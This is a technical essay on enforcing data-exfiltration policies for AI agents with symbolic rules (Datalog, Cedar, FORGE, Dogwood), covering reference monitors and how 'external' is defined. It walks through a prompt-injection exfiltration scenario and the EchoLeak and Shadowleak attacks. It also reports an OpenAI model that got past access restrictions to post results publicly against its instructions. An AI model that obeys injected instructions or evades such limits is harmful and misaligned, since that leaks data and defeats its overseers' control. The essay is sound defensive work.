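# Symbolic rules that stop AI agents sending data outside an organisation without human approval

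## How an AI agent can send data out of an organisation

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools in a loop. A language model alone only produces text, but tools let it read files, query databases, send email and make requests to websites. Hong, She and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* that companies now use agents in customer support, healthcare and software development. An agent in such a job may well have access both to internal records and to a way of sending data outside the organisation, so its operator has reason to limit what it may do.

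An organisation can state limits on an AI agent's actions in ordinary language, as it would for its employees, or write them as symbolic rules. These are conditions in a formal language that a program outside the model checks before an action takes effect. The idea comes from access control in computer security, which has long used fixed rules to decide who may open which record. Many companies would want the limit "Company data must not be sent to an external URL without human approval." A person can understand this sentence immediately, but a program can test it only after someone has defined what counts as company data, as external and as approval.

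### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The software around the model first assembles the model's input, called a prompt, from the operator's instructions, a description of each available tool, and the user's request. The model returns either a final message for the user, which ends the task, or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with particular arguments. In one of Bolin's examples, the function is "shell" and the argument is a command that prints the contents of a file. The software runs the command, appends the output to the prompt, and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The loop repeats until the model stops requesting tools, and Bolin notes that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls before it hands control back to the user.

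The model only outputs text, and ordinary software turns that text into actions such as opening a file or sending data over a network. Another program can therefore intervene after the model requests an action and before the software carries it out. A step is an action that the agent has proposed and that a program can still stop. Most steps are tool calls. A workflow is the whole sequence of steps that carries out one task. It may involve several agents, because one agent can call another as a tool.

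The loop also puts the operator's instructions, the user's request and the contents of every file the agent has opened into the same prompt. Codex labels messages with roles (system, developer, user and assistant, in descending order of priority) to indicate how much weight each should have. But the labels are just more input to a trained model, and nothing in the loop prevents the model from treating a sentence in a file as an instruction.

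### A supplier's document and a customer file

Suppose a company's agent has three tools: `read_file`, which returns the contents of a file; `http_request`, which exchanges data with a web address; and `send_email`. An employee asks the agent to summarise a document from a supplier and to email her the summary. Someone has planted a line of invisible text in the document, with an instruction to post the company's customer file to an outside address. The workflow can then run like this:

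1. The agent proposes `read_file` on the supplier's document. The software runs the call and adds the text to the prompt, hidden line included.
2. The model treats the hidden line as part of its task and proposes `read_file` on the customer file. The software adds the customer records to the prompt.
3. The model proposes `http_request`, with the outside address as destination and the customer records as content. The software sends the request.
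4. The model writes the summary and proposes `send_email` to the employee, who gets what she asked for.

No data leaves the company until the `http_request` runs. After that, nobody can get the records back, and the summary in the employee's inbox gives her no reason to suspect anything.

Security researchers call the hidden line a prompt injection, meaning text in the material an agent reads that the agent treats as an instruction. OWASP, a body that publishes rankings of software risks, puts prompt injection at the top of its list for AI applications, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*. The article reports on guidance by Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon's cloud division AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. They say risk concentrates when a single agent has access to sensitive data, a way to communicate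 externally, and exposure to untrusted content. The agent in the example has all three. Rittenhouse and Johnson would split them up so that no component has all three, which is sound advice where the work allows it. It would be easy here, because summarising a supplier's document doesn't require the customer file. It is harder for an agent that checks a supplier's delivery terms against customers' orders and then writes to the supplier, because that task involves all three.

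The transfer is an exfiltration. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Defending against data exfiltration threats* (2023) defines exfiltration as the unauthorised transfer of data from a network, system or device, a definition it takes from NIST, the American standards institute. The identical `http_request` would be legitimate if a manager had approved sending the same records to the same address, for example because an outside auditor needed them. Under the company's written policy, a transfer is authorised only if a human has approved it, and the bytes of the request don't show whether anyone has.

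The tool's name also reveals little about whether a call is safe. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example in which the data leaves by email. The same `send_email` call may be safe when its text draws only on a public document and unsafe when it draws on both an untrusted document and a sensitive file. A check based only on which tool the agent calls would have to block both messages or allow both.

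### The same transfer without an attacker

The Canadian guidance treats exfiltration mostly as something that hostile actors do. NIST's wording for the corresponding security control, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *SC-7(10) Prevent Exfiltration*, covers both intentional and unintentional exfiltration. This broader definition is more useful for agents, because an agent can make the transfer in step 3 even when there is no hidden text.

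The agent could simply make a mistake. Suppose the employee asks for a list of customers who buy the supplier's product, in a spreadsheet format that the agent's own tools cannot produce. The agent finds a free conversion website and uploads the customer file to it. This upload uses the same kind of `http_request`, sends the same file, and has no one's approval. Hong and colleagues give the example of a company rule that refunds above $50 require approval. Either an attack or an honest error can break such a rule, and the harm to the company may be equal. The same rule can therefore be classed under "security" if the concern is attacks, or "safety" if the concern is errors.

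An agent can also send data out by pursuing its task too zealously. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one such case. OpenAI had given an internal model a public benchmark, a contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only to the company's Slack. The model instead followed the benchmark's own instructions, which ask participants to submit results to a public GitHub repository, and got past restrictions on external access to do so. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but several other participants had already seen it and built on the method in their own entries.

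No one had attacked the model, and the benchmark's instructions were ordinary. The leak exposed a training technique rather than a customer list, so the damage was presumably small, but under the written policy it still counted as putting company data on an external site without approval. OpenAI paused internal access after this and other incidents, then added a monitor that reviews an agent's whole course of action. When OpenAI replayed earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. They missed some, all of which OpenAI judged to be low in severity.

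A check on step 3 therefore should not depend on knowing why the agent proposed it. In their threat model, Palumbo and colleagues treat the agent as a black box that may misunderstand its task, follow an injected instruction or attempt arbitrary actions. They ask only whether the proposed action is allowed.

### The Microsoft 365 Copilot vulnerability

Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely sold assistant that answers questions using an organisation's own content, such as its email, had a flaw that allowed an attack much like the one in the supplier example. Microsoft disclosed the flaw in June 2025 as CVE-2025-32711 (CVE is the public register of software vulnerabilities). In a single sentence, which the vulnerability database GCVE (2025) reproduces in full, Microsoft describes a command injection that "allows an unauthorized attacker to disclose information over a network." Spain's national cybersecurity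 institute, INCIBE, uses the same words in its entry, *CVE-2025-32711* (2025).

The security firm Aim Security found the flaw and named it EchoLeak. The case study *EchoLeak* (2025) reports that an outsider could obtain sensitive data from a victim's Copilot session without the victim clicking on anything. The attack started with an email from the attacker. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the assistant in the researchers' controlled demonstration retrieved data from well beyond that email and passed it to where an attacker could observe it.

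Microsoft scored the vulnerability's severity at 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the American National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5 (high). Both scores are based on a serious loss of confidentiality from an attack that requires no privileges or user action. Only Microsoft's score also includes effects beyond the vulnerable component and a limited ability for the attacker to alter data.

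The case shows what an attacker could have done to a deployed assistant, but it seems that no customer's data was stolen this way. Microsoft reported no known exploitation against customers, and CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, entered "none" under exploitation three days after publication. Microsoft fixed the flaw in its own hosted service, so customers did not need to install an update.

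*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also describes a second demonstration, Shadowleak, in which researchers used an email with hidden instructions to get ChatGPT's Deep Research function to send out data from an inbox. They reported that the attack worked in every controlled test. The outgoing request came from the provider's servers, so a company that monitored only its employees' browsers and computers could have missed it.

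Microsoft had placed a trained classifier in front of Copilot to recognise injected instructions, but the *EchoLeak* case study reports that the attack got past it.

### Prompt instruction, neural guardrail, symbolic rule

A company can use three methods to impose its policy on the agent in the supplier example, and may well combine them.

The easiest safeguard to add is a prompt instruction. The company puts its policy in the text that the model receives at the start of every task and relies on the model to comply. Palumbo and colleagues call this a "best-effort heuristic", and in one small test of theirs, an agent with such an instruction sent out the secret data in all five attacks. Long workflows add to the problem because the instruction becomes a smaller part of the prompt as the prompt grows. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs and had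 to train them specifically to do so.

A neural guardrail is a check by a trained model other than the agent. It may be a classifier that scans incoming documents for injected instructions, like the one that screens Copilot's input, or a second language model that judges each proposed tool call. In the example, the second model would read the `http_request` and the policy and assess whether the request breaches the policy.

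A symbolic rule is a company policy written as a condition over recorded facts. For example, a rule can deny any request that carries company data to an external address unless an approval is on file. A program evaluates the condition without using a language model, and the same facts always give the same verdict.

Prompt instructions and neural guardrails both depend on how a trained model responds to text. Training makes the wanted response more likely but does not rule out others. An attacker may therefore find an input that makes the agent ignore the instruction or makes the guardrail approve a tool call it should block, and no one can prove in advance that this will not happen.

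How much this matters depends on scale and on how much damage a single failure can do. If an agent broke the policy in only one workflow out of a thousand, and the failures were independent, a company that ran a thousand workflows would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one leak. An attacker who can keep trying with different wording raises that chance. Rittenhouse and Johnson write that "the model is never the control". Hong and colleagues argue that where one leaked database can do severe damage, a company needs to know whether it can rule certain actions out, rather than how an agent behaves on average.

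A company could prevent the transfer by removing the agent's access to `http_request` and external email. Palumbo and colleagues consider such restrictions too coarse because they block legitimate work as well as attacks. The restrictions also would not implement the written policy, which allows external transfers once a person has approved them.

OpenAI's account of its own model gives a serious reason to doubt any check that works step by step. Each action in a long run can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would have approved. This is a weakness of rules that check only the current tool call. It is less of a problem for a rule that can also use the record of what the agent has read and done, which is why Palumbo and colleagues design theirs that way. Their guarantee still holds only if the program intercepts every relevant action before it takes effect, the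 facts it receives are true, and the rule expresses what the company meant.

A symbolic rule also does not prevent the injection. The model in the example may still read the hidden line, open the customer file and propose the `http_request`. The software then holds the request while the program evaluates the rule.

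## What a symbolic rule is and how it is checked before each step

The company's policy fits on one line of Datalog, a language of if-then rules that computer scientists first developed for querying databases:

```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), CarriesCompanyData(a), not Approved(a).
```

The sign `:-` means "if", each comma means "and", and *a* stands for the step the agent has just proposed. The rule means "deny step *a* if *a* sends something outside the company, *a* carries company data, and there is no record that anyone approved *a*".

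Palumbo and colleagues write policies in this form for FORGE, their program for checking an agent's steps while it works. Their example rule denies an external send that depends on both untrusted text and sensitive data. The rule above does not require untrusted text, because the company's policy also covers honest mistakes, and it adds the exception for approval.

`ExternalSend`, `CarriesCompanyData` and `Approved` are predicates, meaning conditions that a rule can test. A fact states that a predicate holds of something in particular, as `ExternalSend(step3)` does for the third step in the supplier example. The software around the agent supplies some facts, such as which tool the agent called and which file came back. The policy engine, which is the program that evaluates the rules, derives further facts from these. Two more rules can define what it means for a step to carry company data:

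```
CarriesCompanyData(e) :- CompanyData(e).
CarriesCompanyData(e) :- DependsOn(e, f), CarriesCompanyData(f).
```

Anything labelled as company data carries company data, and so does anything that depends on it. The second line refers to itself, so the engine can follow a chain of any length, for example from a file to its summary to an email that quotes the summary.

### Missing facts and conflicting rules

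Datalog treats any statement that the engine cannot derive as false. Logicians call this the closed-world assumption. If a manager approved the transfer by phone and nobody recorded it, the engine has no fact `Approved(step3)`, so `not Approved(step3)` is true and the rule denies the transfer. That costs somebody a few minutes. The same convention is dangerous for the other two conditions. If nobody has labelled the customer file, the engine treats `CarriesCompanyData(step3)` as false and never derives the denial. A cautious author can turn the test around, so that every tool result counts as company data unless a fact records it as public:

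```
CarriesCompanyData(e) :- ToolResult(e, t), not Public(e).
```

A forgotten label then causes a needless denial instead of a leak.

Rules cannot use `not` in a circular way. Suppose one rule approves a step whenever the engine has not denied it, and another denies every step that is not approved. These rules don't determine whether the step is approved or denied. Datalog prevents such circles through stratified negation, which sorts predicates into layers so that the engine finishes working out `Approved` before any rule uses `not Approved`. Evaluation on a finite set of facts then always ends and gives exactly one result.

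The company also has to decide what happens when no rule covers a step. In FORGE a rule can derive `Allow(a)` as well as `Deny(a)`, and the operator chooses a default verdict for steps where the engine derives neither. Suppose the company gives the agent a new tool that posts to a public forum, and nobody adds it to the definition of `ExternalSend`. The agent can post the customer file if the default is to allow, whereas a default of deny blocks it from using the tool until someone writes a rule to permit it.

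Default deny is an old principle in computer security. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, advised designers to base access on permission rather than exclusion. *Brain API* (2026), which describes a control system for agents, warns that running policies written for default deny under default allow would be "a silent and total inversion of intent". Default deny can also refuse too much. *Brain API* compares its system with the reference implementation of Cedar, a policy language from AWS, on 81 requests. The system admitted none of the requests that Cedar denies, but it refused three of the ten that Cedar admits.

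With default deny, the company needs some permissions before its agent can do anything:

```
Allow(a) :- ToolCall(a, "read_file").
Allow(a) :- ToolCall(a, "http_request").
Allow(a) :- ToolCall(a, "send_email").
```

For the upload of the customer file, the engine now derives both `Allow(step3)` and `Deny(step3)`. FORGE resolves the conflict in favour of the denial. If permissions won, the general permission to use `http_request` would cancel the data rule, and so could any permission another department added later. Because denials win, nobody can weaken the data rule by adding a permission, and any exception has to be written into the denial itself, as `not Approved(a)` is.

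### The same rule in Cedar

*AutoCedar* (2026) gives the general form of a Cedar rule: an effect, which is either `permit` or `forbid`, then a principal (who is acting), an action and a resource, and finally optional conditions after `when` and `unless`. The company's policy could look like this:

```
permit (principal,
        action in [Action::"http_request", Action::"send_email"],
        resource);

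forbid (principal,
        action in [Action::"http_request", Action::"send_email"],
        resource)
when   { context.external && context.carriesCompanyData }
unless { context.approved };
```

The Cedar version reaches the same verdicts as the Datalog version when given the same facts about the same two tools. Cedar itself denies by default and gives `forbid` priority over `permit`, so the operator has no default to set. The operator can also write a schema, which lists the attributes and actions that rules may mention. Cedar's validator can then check each rule against the schema and catch misspelt attributes before the rule goes into service.

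A Datalog rule set can itself define how company data passes from a file to a summary to an email. The Cedar rule is short partly because it doesn't trace the data. Other software has to trace it beforehand and put the answer, true or false, into `context.carriesCompanyData`, where `context` is the information that accompanies each request.

Cedar can compare one piece of information with another. This matters for approvals because permission to send records to the auditor's address should not release a request to a different address. Simpler rule languages, such as the one in *Brain API*, cannot make such comparisons. That language only compares a field with a fixed value, and it could express less than a quarter of the rules in Cedar's published examples, mostly because the others relate the attributes of two entities.

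### How FORGE checks a step

FORGE records every message, tool call and tool result in an event graph, in which an arrow runs from each event to the later events that may depend on it. It also intercepts each security-sensitive step before the step can affect anything outside. It does both using small pieces of code inserted where the agent's software calls the model and where it runs tools. This code does not change how the model plans and proposes steps.

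When the agent in the supplier example proposes to upload the customer file, the check proceeds as follows.

1. FORGE suspends the `http_request` and finds the message in which the model asked for it.
2. It waits until the policy engine has received every event on which that message depends. The event graph reaches the engine as a stream of updates, and without the wait the engine might judge the upload before it had the fact that the agent had read the customer file.
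3. It collects facts about the action (the tool and its arguments), about identity (who is acting and in what role, taken from validated credentials) and about history (the relevant part of the event graph).
4. The engine derives everything that follows from these facts and the rules.
5. If the results include a denial, FORGE blocks the call and returns the reason. If they include a permission and no denial, it releases the call. If they include neither, it applies the default.

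For the upload, the facts collected in step 3 of the check might be these, where `result1` is the text of the supplier's document and `result2` is the customer records:

```
ToolCall(step3, "http_request").
ExternalSend(step3).
RequestedBy(step3, "purchasing_clerk").
CompanyData(result2).
DependsOn(step3, result1).
DependsOn(step3, result2).
```

The engine derives `CarriesCompanyData(result2)` from `CompanyData(result2)`. Since the upload depends on those records, the engine also derives `CarriesCompanyData(step3)`. There is no fact `Approved(step3)`, so all three conditions hold and the engine derives `Deny(step3)`. It also derives `Allow(step3)` from the general permission for `http_request`, but the denial takes priority, so nothing is sent to the outside address.

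The agent receives an explanation of the denial and can carry on. It can still email the summary to the employee, because her address is inside the company and so `ExternalSend` does not hold. If it tries to send the customer file by another route, FORGE checks that attempt as a new step in the same way.

If a manager had approved this upload, the facts would include `Approved(step3)`. The engine would then not derive a denial, so the general permission would apply and FORGE would release the request. FORGE can also add a password or access key that the website requires when it releases the request, so that these credentials stay out of the agent's prompt.

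### Asking a person

A denial is often the wrong final answer to an unapproved transfer, since a manager might gladly approve it if somebody asked. Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, describe software for running agents in which each check has one of three outcomes. They define the decision as a function of the tool, its arguments, the current state and the policy in force:

D(tool, arguments, state, policy) ∈ {ALLOW, PROMPT, DENY}

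PROMPT means Agentao holds the call and asks for confirmation. The call runs if the answer is yes, and if it is no, the model receives a message that the call was cancelled. A rule in Agentao consists of tests on the tool's name, the arguments and the state, and the outcome if all three succeed. For the company's policy, the rule would test that the tool is `http_request`, that the address is external and that the state shows company data in use, and the outcome would be PROMPT.

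Agentao resolves conflicts differently from FORGE. It first denies any call that fails a built-in safety check, breaks read-only mode or is prohibited for the current run. It then goes through the operator's rules in order and applies the first one that matches. A broad ALLOW for `http_request` placed above the company's rule would release the upload without asking anyone, so whoever writes the rules has to get the order right. If no rule matches, Agentao asks a person when the tool is flagged "requires confirmation" and otherwise allows the call. Known tools without a flag are therefore allowed by default, although Jin and colleagues call the procedure conservative because unknown tools and malformed calls fail. A company that used Agentao for this policy would have to flag every tool that can send data out.

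If a rule language has only two verdicts, the software around it can add the third. *OpenKedge* (2026), a system for governing changes that agents make, uses the language Cedar, which only returns Allow or Deny. OpenKedge marks certain rules as needing a person, and the software around Cedar turns the result of such a rule into "escalate". In Datalog, the company could replace `Deny(a)` with `Ask(a)` in its rule and rank the verdicts so that a denial overrides a question and a question overrides a permission. It could then keep `Deny` for data that must never leave, even with approval.

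### What a rule can remember

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) gives a good example for telling rule languages apart. An agent uploads a harmless status report to an outside site. It then copies the company's confidential inventory into the report file and uploads the file again. The rules should allow the first upload and block the second, although the two commands are identical.

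Cedar cannot distinguish them by the command alone. It is stateless, meaning that the same request always gets the same answer, whatever happened earlier. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) notes that request-by-request authorisation in general suits single requests but not workflows that depend on the order of actions. However, statelessness lets an auditor reproduce any decision from the request, and lets automated tools analyse a whole set of Cedar rules for mistakes. Other software can still put a summary of past events into the request. *OpenKedge* does this to forbid an agent with a low trust score from changing a record that a person has edited within the past hour.

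A language with memory of events can express the order of actions directly. The simplest case needs two states. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, describes a monitor that starts in the state "no file read", moves to the state "file read" as soon as the program reads a file, and from then on stops any attempt to send a message. Dogwood, an extension of Cedar that AWS released in 2026, provides more detailed conditions on the past. A rule that releases an upload only after a matching approval could look like this, adapted from an example about selling shares in AWS's *Temporal policies*:

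```
permit (principal, action == AgentCore::Action::"http_request", resource)
when temporal {
  formerly within 1h AgentCore::Action::"approve_transfer"::response{
    eventResource: resource,
    input.url: context.input.url,
    input.body: context.input.body,
    output.approved: true
  }
};
```

The rule permits the request if an approval tool returned "approved" for the same address and content within the past hour. It is stricter than the company's policy because it requires approval for every web request, including those that carry no company data.

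Rules that depend on past actions introduce their own errors. Dogwood keeps a separate history for each session, the caller supplies the session's identifier, and a new session starts with an empty history. This is harmless for the rule above, because a request with no approval in its history fails. But a rule that forbids uploads after the agent has read the customer file would no longer block them in a new session, even if the agent still had the records in its prompt. Simultaneous calls can also cause errors. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) recounts AWS's example of three transfers of $2,000 each under a cap of $5,000. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three if the requests arrive before any transfer completes, so it has to add up requests instead. Cedar's analysis tools also cannot analyse policies with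 conditions on history, which is why AWS made Dogwood a separate language.

Rules written in recursive Datalog can use provenance, the record of which earlier inputs and results may have influenced a step. An event history shows that the agent read the inventory before the second upload, while provenance also shows how the inventory may have reached that upload, through any number of copies or agents. Tether does something similar by labelling each file and passing the label on to every copy. Sistla and colleagues point out that rules over a plain event history have to spell out such a path for a fixed number of copies.

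Provenance makes little difference for a single agent, because FORGE treats each message from the model as depending on everything in its prompt. Once the customer file is in the prompt, every later step by that agent counts as carrying company data, much as under Schneider's two-state monitor. Provenance helps when several agents share the work, because FORGE can distinguish an agent that received something derived from the file from one that did not. The drawback is again in analysis. Palumbo and colleagues can search a Datalog policy for contradictions and redundant rules before deployment, but the search may miss some if the policy is fully recursive.

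### What a monitor can and cannot enforce

All of these systems are based on the reference monitor, a design that Anderson (1972) described in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force. A reference monitor is a component that checks every attempt by a program to use a protected resource. Programs must be unable to bypass it or tamper with it, and it must be small enough for people to verify that it works correctly. A language model meets none of these requirements well, which is one reason to put the check in a separate program. AWS puts it in a gateway between the agent and its tools. The policy engine evaluates each request before the agent can access the tool, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*.

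Schneider worked out which policies such a monitor can enforce. His monitor sees the steps of one run as they happen and can stop the run, but it cannot see the future or other possible runs. Write ok(σ) for the monitor's test on a run σ. The policy must then meet three conditions:

1. A system obeys the policy exactly when ok(σ) holds for each of its runs, taken one at a time.
2. If ok(τ) fails for an unfinished run τ, it fails for every continuation of τ. The run might end at any moment, so the monitor cannot let a violation stand in the hope that a later step will repair it.
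3. If ok(σ) fails, it already fails for some finite beginning of σ, because the monitor has to step in at some definite point.

Policies that meet these conditions are safety properties, which state that some bad thing never happens. The company's rule is a safety property because it forbids external transfers of company data without prior approval, and no later step can undo such a transfer. Basin and colleagues (2012) classify history-based access rules in general as safety properties.

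A small change of wording can make a policy impossible to enforce just by stopping steps. "Every request for approval must eventually get an answer" is not a safety property, because an answer could still come however long the employee has waited, so there is no step at which a monitor could stop a violation. According to InfoQ, AWS plans to add requirements of this kind to Dogwood. A monitor that can also act, for instance by forwarding the request to a second manager, can do more to enforce them.

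A monitor cannot enforce every safety property. Suppose the policy allowed a transfer to go ahead as long as a manager approved it within 24 hours afterwards. This is a safety property, because after a day without approval the violation is final. But the monitor could not prevent that violation, because it cannot stop time from passing. Schneider makes this point about time limits in general. In practice the company has to require approval before the transfer, as its policy does.

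A stricter policy would forbid anything an outsider sees from depending on the customer file. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, explain why a single run cannot show whether a system obeys such a policy. They imagine a system that unpredictably outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so it satisfies the policy that possible outputs must not depend on secrets. A second system violates the policy because it always outputs the secret bit. If the secret is 1, both systems can output 1, so an observer who sees only that run cannot tell which system produced it.

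Suppose an agent reads a customer file and then writes to a supplier, "Delivery on Friday suits us." Whether this message reveals anything about customers depends on what the agent would have written if the file had been different. A monitor that sees only the actual message cannot determine this.

Rules therefore enforce a stricter condition that a monitor can check. If an agent may send nothing after reading the file, everything it sends must leave before the reading and so cannot depend on the file's contents. Schneider observes that all monitors said to prevent information flow work this way, enforcing a policy that rules out flow but also forbids some harmless runs. For example, Tether treats a script that reads one file and then writes another as having copied data between them, even if it has not. The company's rule would hold back the message about Friday until somebody approved it.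 That is probably a reasonable trade for protecting a customer database, but an agent that writes to suppliers all day would need many approvals.

### Why the rule excludes unapproved transfers

The argument that the rule keeps company data inside unless a person approves the transfer has five premises:

1. Every step that can send anything out of the company passes an enforcement point, where the software holds it until the verdict arrives and obeys the verdict.
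2. Whenever a step is an external transfer, the engine has the fact `ExternalSend` for it.
3. Whenever a step carries company data, the engine can derive `CarriesCompanyData` for it.
4. The engine has the fact `Approved` for a step only if a person really approved that step.
5. The rule means what the written policy means: its three predicates cover what the company intended by "external URL", "company data" and "human approval".

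Suppose an agent sent company data to an external URL without approval. The three predicates are meant to cover this case (premise 5). The software held the step and requested a verdict from the engine (premise 1). The engine had or could derive `ExternalSend` and `CarriesCompanyData` for the step (premises 2 and 3), but it had no `Approved` fact because nobody had approved the step (premise 4). The engine therefore derived a denial, which overrode any permission, and the software blocked the step. This contradicts the assumption that the agent sent the data, so if all five premises hold, no such transfer can occur, regardless of the model's goal.

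## What counts as an external transfer

The rule can stop an upload only if the policy engine has the fact `ExternalSend` for it. Somebody at the company therefore has to define external transfers precisely enough for software to recognise one. The definition has two halves:

```
ExternalSend(a) :- Reaches(a, d), not Inside(d).
```

`Reaches(a, d)` means that step *a* may cause data to arrive at destination *d*. `Inside(d)` means that *d* counts as part of the company. The engine treats a destination as external unless it has an `Inside` fact for it.

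### Four meanings of "external"

The simplest test treats a destination as external if its IP address lies outside the company's own network. This suits a company that runs all its own servers. But a company that rents its email and file storage from a cloud provider keeps its documents at outside addresses, so the test would flag every file it saves there. The test can also miss external transfers, because `send_email` often passes the message to the company's own mail server, and the agent's connection stays inside the network even if the recipient is outside the company.

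Outside services also change their numerical addresses, so *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for running agents securely on clusters of machines, relies on host names. A request to an inside address can also be unsafe. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) recommends blocking an agent's requests to private addresses and administrative services unless the work requires them. Those requests are not external transfers, so the company needs a separate rule for them.

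A second test uses the domain name. In one experiment, Palumbo and colleagues check the "to" argument of each email and treat recipients at an outside domain, such as xyz.com, as external. The test is easy to compute, but it fails on a shared cloud service, where the company's folder and a supplier's folder have the same domain.

A rule has to check who controls the receiving account to tell the two folders apart. *Environment Steering* (2026), a paper on data-flow rules for agents, recommends guarding the recipient, URL, account or remote owner. It excludes local file paths because restricting them breaks legitimate work without preventing exfiltration. Someone must record who owns each account, though, because a URL often doesn't show this.

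Finally, a company could treat any party that has agreed in writing to protect its data as part of the organisation. No program can tell from a request whether such an agreement exists, so the legal department would have to maintain a list of these parties.

These tests give different results for ordinary destinations. A subsidiary with its own network and domain is external by the first two tests, but internal by the control test if the parent company runs its accounts. A contractor who uses her own mailbox is external by network, domain and control, but may be internal by contract. If the company gives her a mailbox on its own domain, the domain test counts it as internal, although the same person reads the mail.

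A tool that runs on another firm's server is easier to overlook. The agent might see a function `convert_file` whose only argument is a file's contents, with no address shown. Every call still sends those contents to that firm, so the company has to record where each of its tools runs.

The provider of the language model is the most awkward case. A hosted model receives the whole prompt on every turn, including the customer file once the agent has read it. This is an external transfer of company data, whether judged by network, domain or control. If the company required approval for it, someone would have to approve nearly every turn. In practice, the company has to exempt the provider by contract or run the model itself. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* makes a similar exemption in its network settings, which block all outside host names except a short list, typically just the model's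 address. The exemption should cover only that address, since the provider may offer file sharing under the same domain.

It seems best to base the company's rule on who controls the account, because the policy is presumably meant to limit who can read the data. The rule can then include a few named exceptions drawn from contracts. A list of domains is an adequate substitute if only the company has accounts on them.

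### Allowlist or denylist

The definition above uses an allowlist: it lists the destinations that count as inside and treats all others as external. A denylist would list the outside destinations instead:

```
ExternalSend(a) :- Reaches(a, d), KnownOutside(d).
```

Suppose the hidden line in the supplier's document gives an address on a domain that the attacker registered this morning, so it is on neither list. With the allowlist, the upload counts as external and the engine denies it unless someone has approved it. If the engine uses the denylist instead, it never derives `ExternalSend`, and the customer file leaves the organisation. The allowlist also makes an upload to an auditor's new website count as external, which requires one request for approval. A denylist is still useful alongside the allowlist, for destinations that must not receive company data even with approval.

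In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*, Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, recommends denying by default and listing exact hosts instead of wildcards. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on training models by reinforcement learning, describes a working system of this kind for the isolated machines its agents use. An ordered list allows or denies requests by host, path and HTTP method (which distinguishes fetching data from submitting it), and the system denies anything the list doesn't cover. Path rules can distinguish between accounts on a shared service if the path contains the account's name. The system can also log what it would deny without blocking it, so an operator can find missing entries before enforcing the list.

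Network lists like this one contain the outside hosts that an agent may contact. The company should not use such a list to define `Inside`. If it did, adding a public code-hosting site so that the agent could read documentation would also let the agent upload the customer file there without approval.

A company can also draw up a list for each task. In *ClawGuard* (2026), a language model writes the allowed and forbidden domains from the operator's instructions and the user's request alone, before the agent reads any outside material. It also names kinds of command, such as network writes, that the user must see before they run. *Environment Steering* calls an allowlist sufficient against exfiltration when the task itself names the destination, whatever the message contains. That is convincing for an email to one known recipient but too strong for a shared platform because, as Thakker told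 Help Net Security, approving a host means trusting the platform, not everything people can write on it. Some destinations, such as the account number on a bill, come from a document and cannot be listed in advance. *Environment Steering* instead requires them to come from a source trusted for the task.

Strict lists can also cause frequent false alarms, which can teach people to dismiss warnings without reading them, according to OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026).

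### Where a request ends up

A list of trusted domains works only if the software checks the data's final destination against it. Many legitimate websites have redirects, which forward a visitor to another address. OpenAI points out that a link can start on a trusted domain and end on an attacker's, so checking only the first domain would let the link through.

The text of a URL can mislead in other ways. *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (2025) gives two examples. A URL can show a familiar name before an "@" sign when the real host comes after it, and a link shortener hides the destination. The paper's checks look for such signs in the text. They also flag URLs longer than about 54 characters, a rule that would catch many harmless pages.

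The software is safer if it extracts the host as a browser would, stops at every redirect, and submits the next address to the policy engine as a new step. If it looks ahead only a fixed number of redirects, it can miss a later transfer to an external host. *The Silent Spill* (2026), a study that found 12,331 leaks of sensitive data in about 6.1 million public URLs, followed up to three redirects because about 90 per cent of valid pages in a random test resolved within three. That limit is good enough for a survey, but a rule meant to catch every external transfer must also cover longer redirect chains.

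An email to a mailing list on the company's domain can be an external transfer, because the list may have outside subscribers. The software therefore has to look up the list's subscribers before it evaluates the rule.

### What counts as a transfer

A definition of "transfer" that covers only steps that submit content, such as an email or an upload, would miss data sent in URLs. An agent that fetches a page sends the page's URL to the website, and OpenAI notes that websites commonly log these URLs. A URL can contain an email address, a document title or anything else the agent has seen. The software may make the request in the background, to load an image or preview a link, so the user may never notice.

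`Reaches` therefore has to cover every step that may cause data to leave the organisation, whatever its purpose. This includes search queries, because the search company receives the words, and package installs, because they contact a public software registry. Thakker told Help Net Security that most allowlists "quietly fall apart" here because public registries end up on them, and he recommends an internal repository instead. The agent need not make the outside request itself. Willison (2024) describes how chat services such as Slack fetch any posted link to show a title and an image. So a message in the company's own chat can cause a request to an outside website, unless the software that posts it turns previews off.

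The broad definition would make research tedious. An agent that had read the customer file would need approval for every page it fetched afterwards. OpenAI's solution is to let ChatGPT load a page automatically only if an independent web crawler has already recorded the exact URL. The crawler has no access to users' conversations, so a URL that it has found is much less likely to contain anything from them. If the URL is unknown, ChatGPT either looks for another source or shows the user a warning. OpenAI applies the same mechanism, Safe Url, to searches in its Deep Research function. The company could add a similar exception to its rule:

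```
ExternalSend(a) :- Reaches(a, d), not Inside(d), not KnownPublicUrl(a).
```

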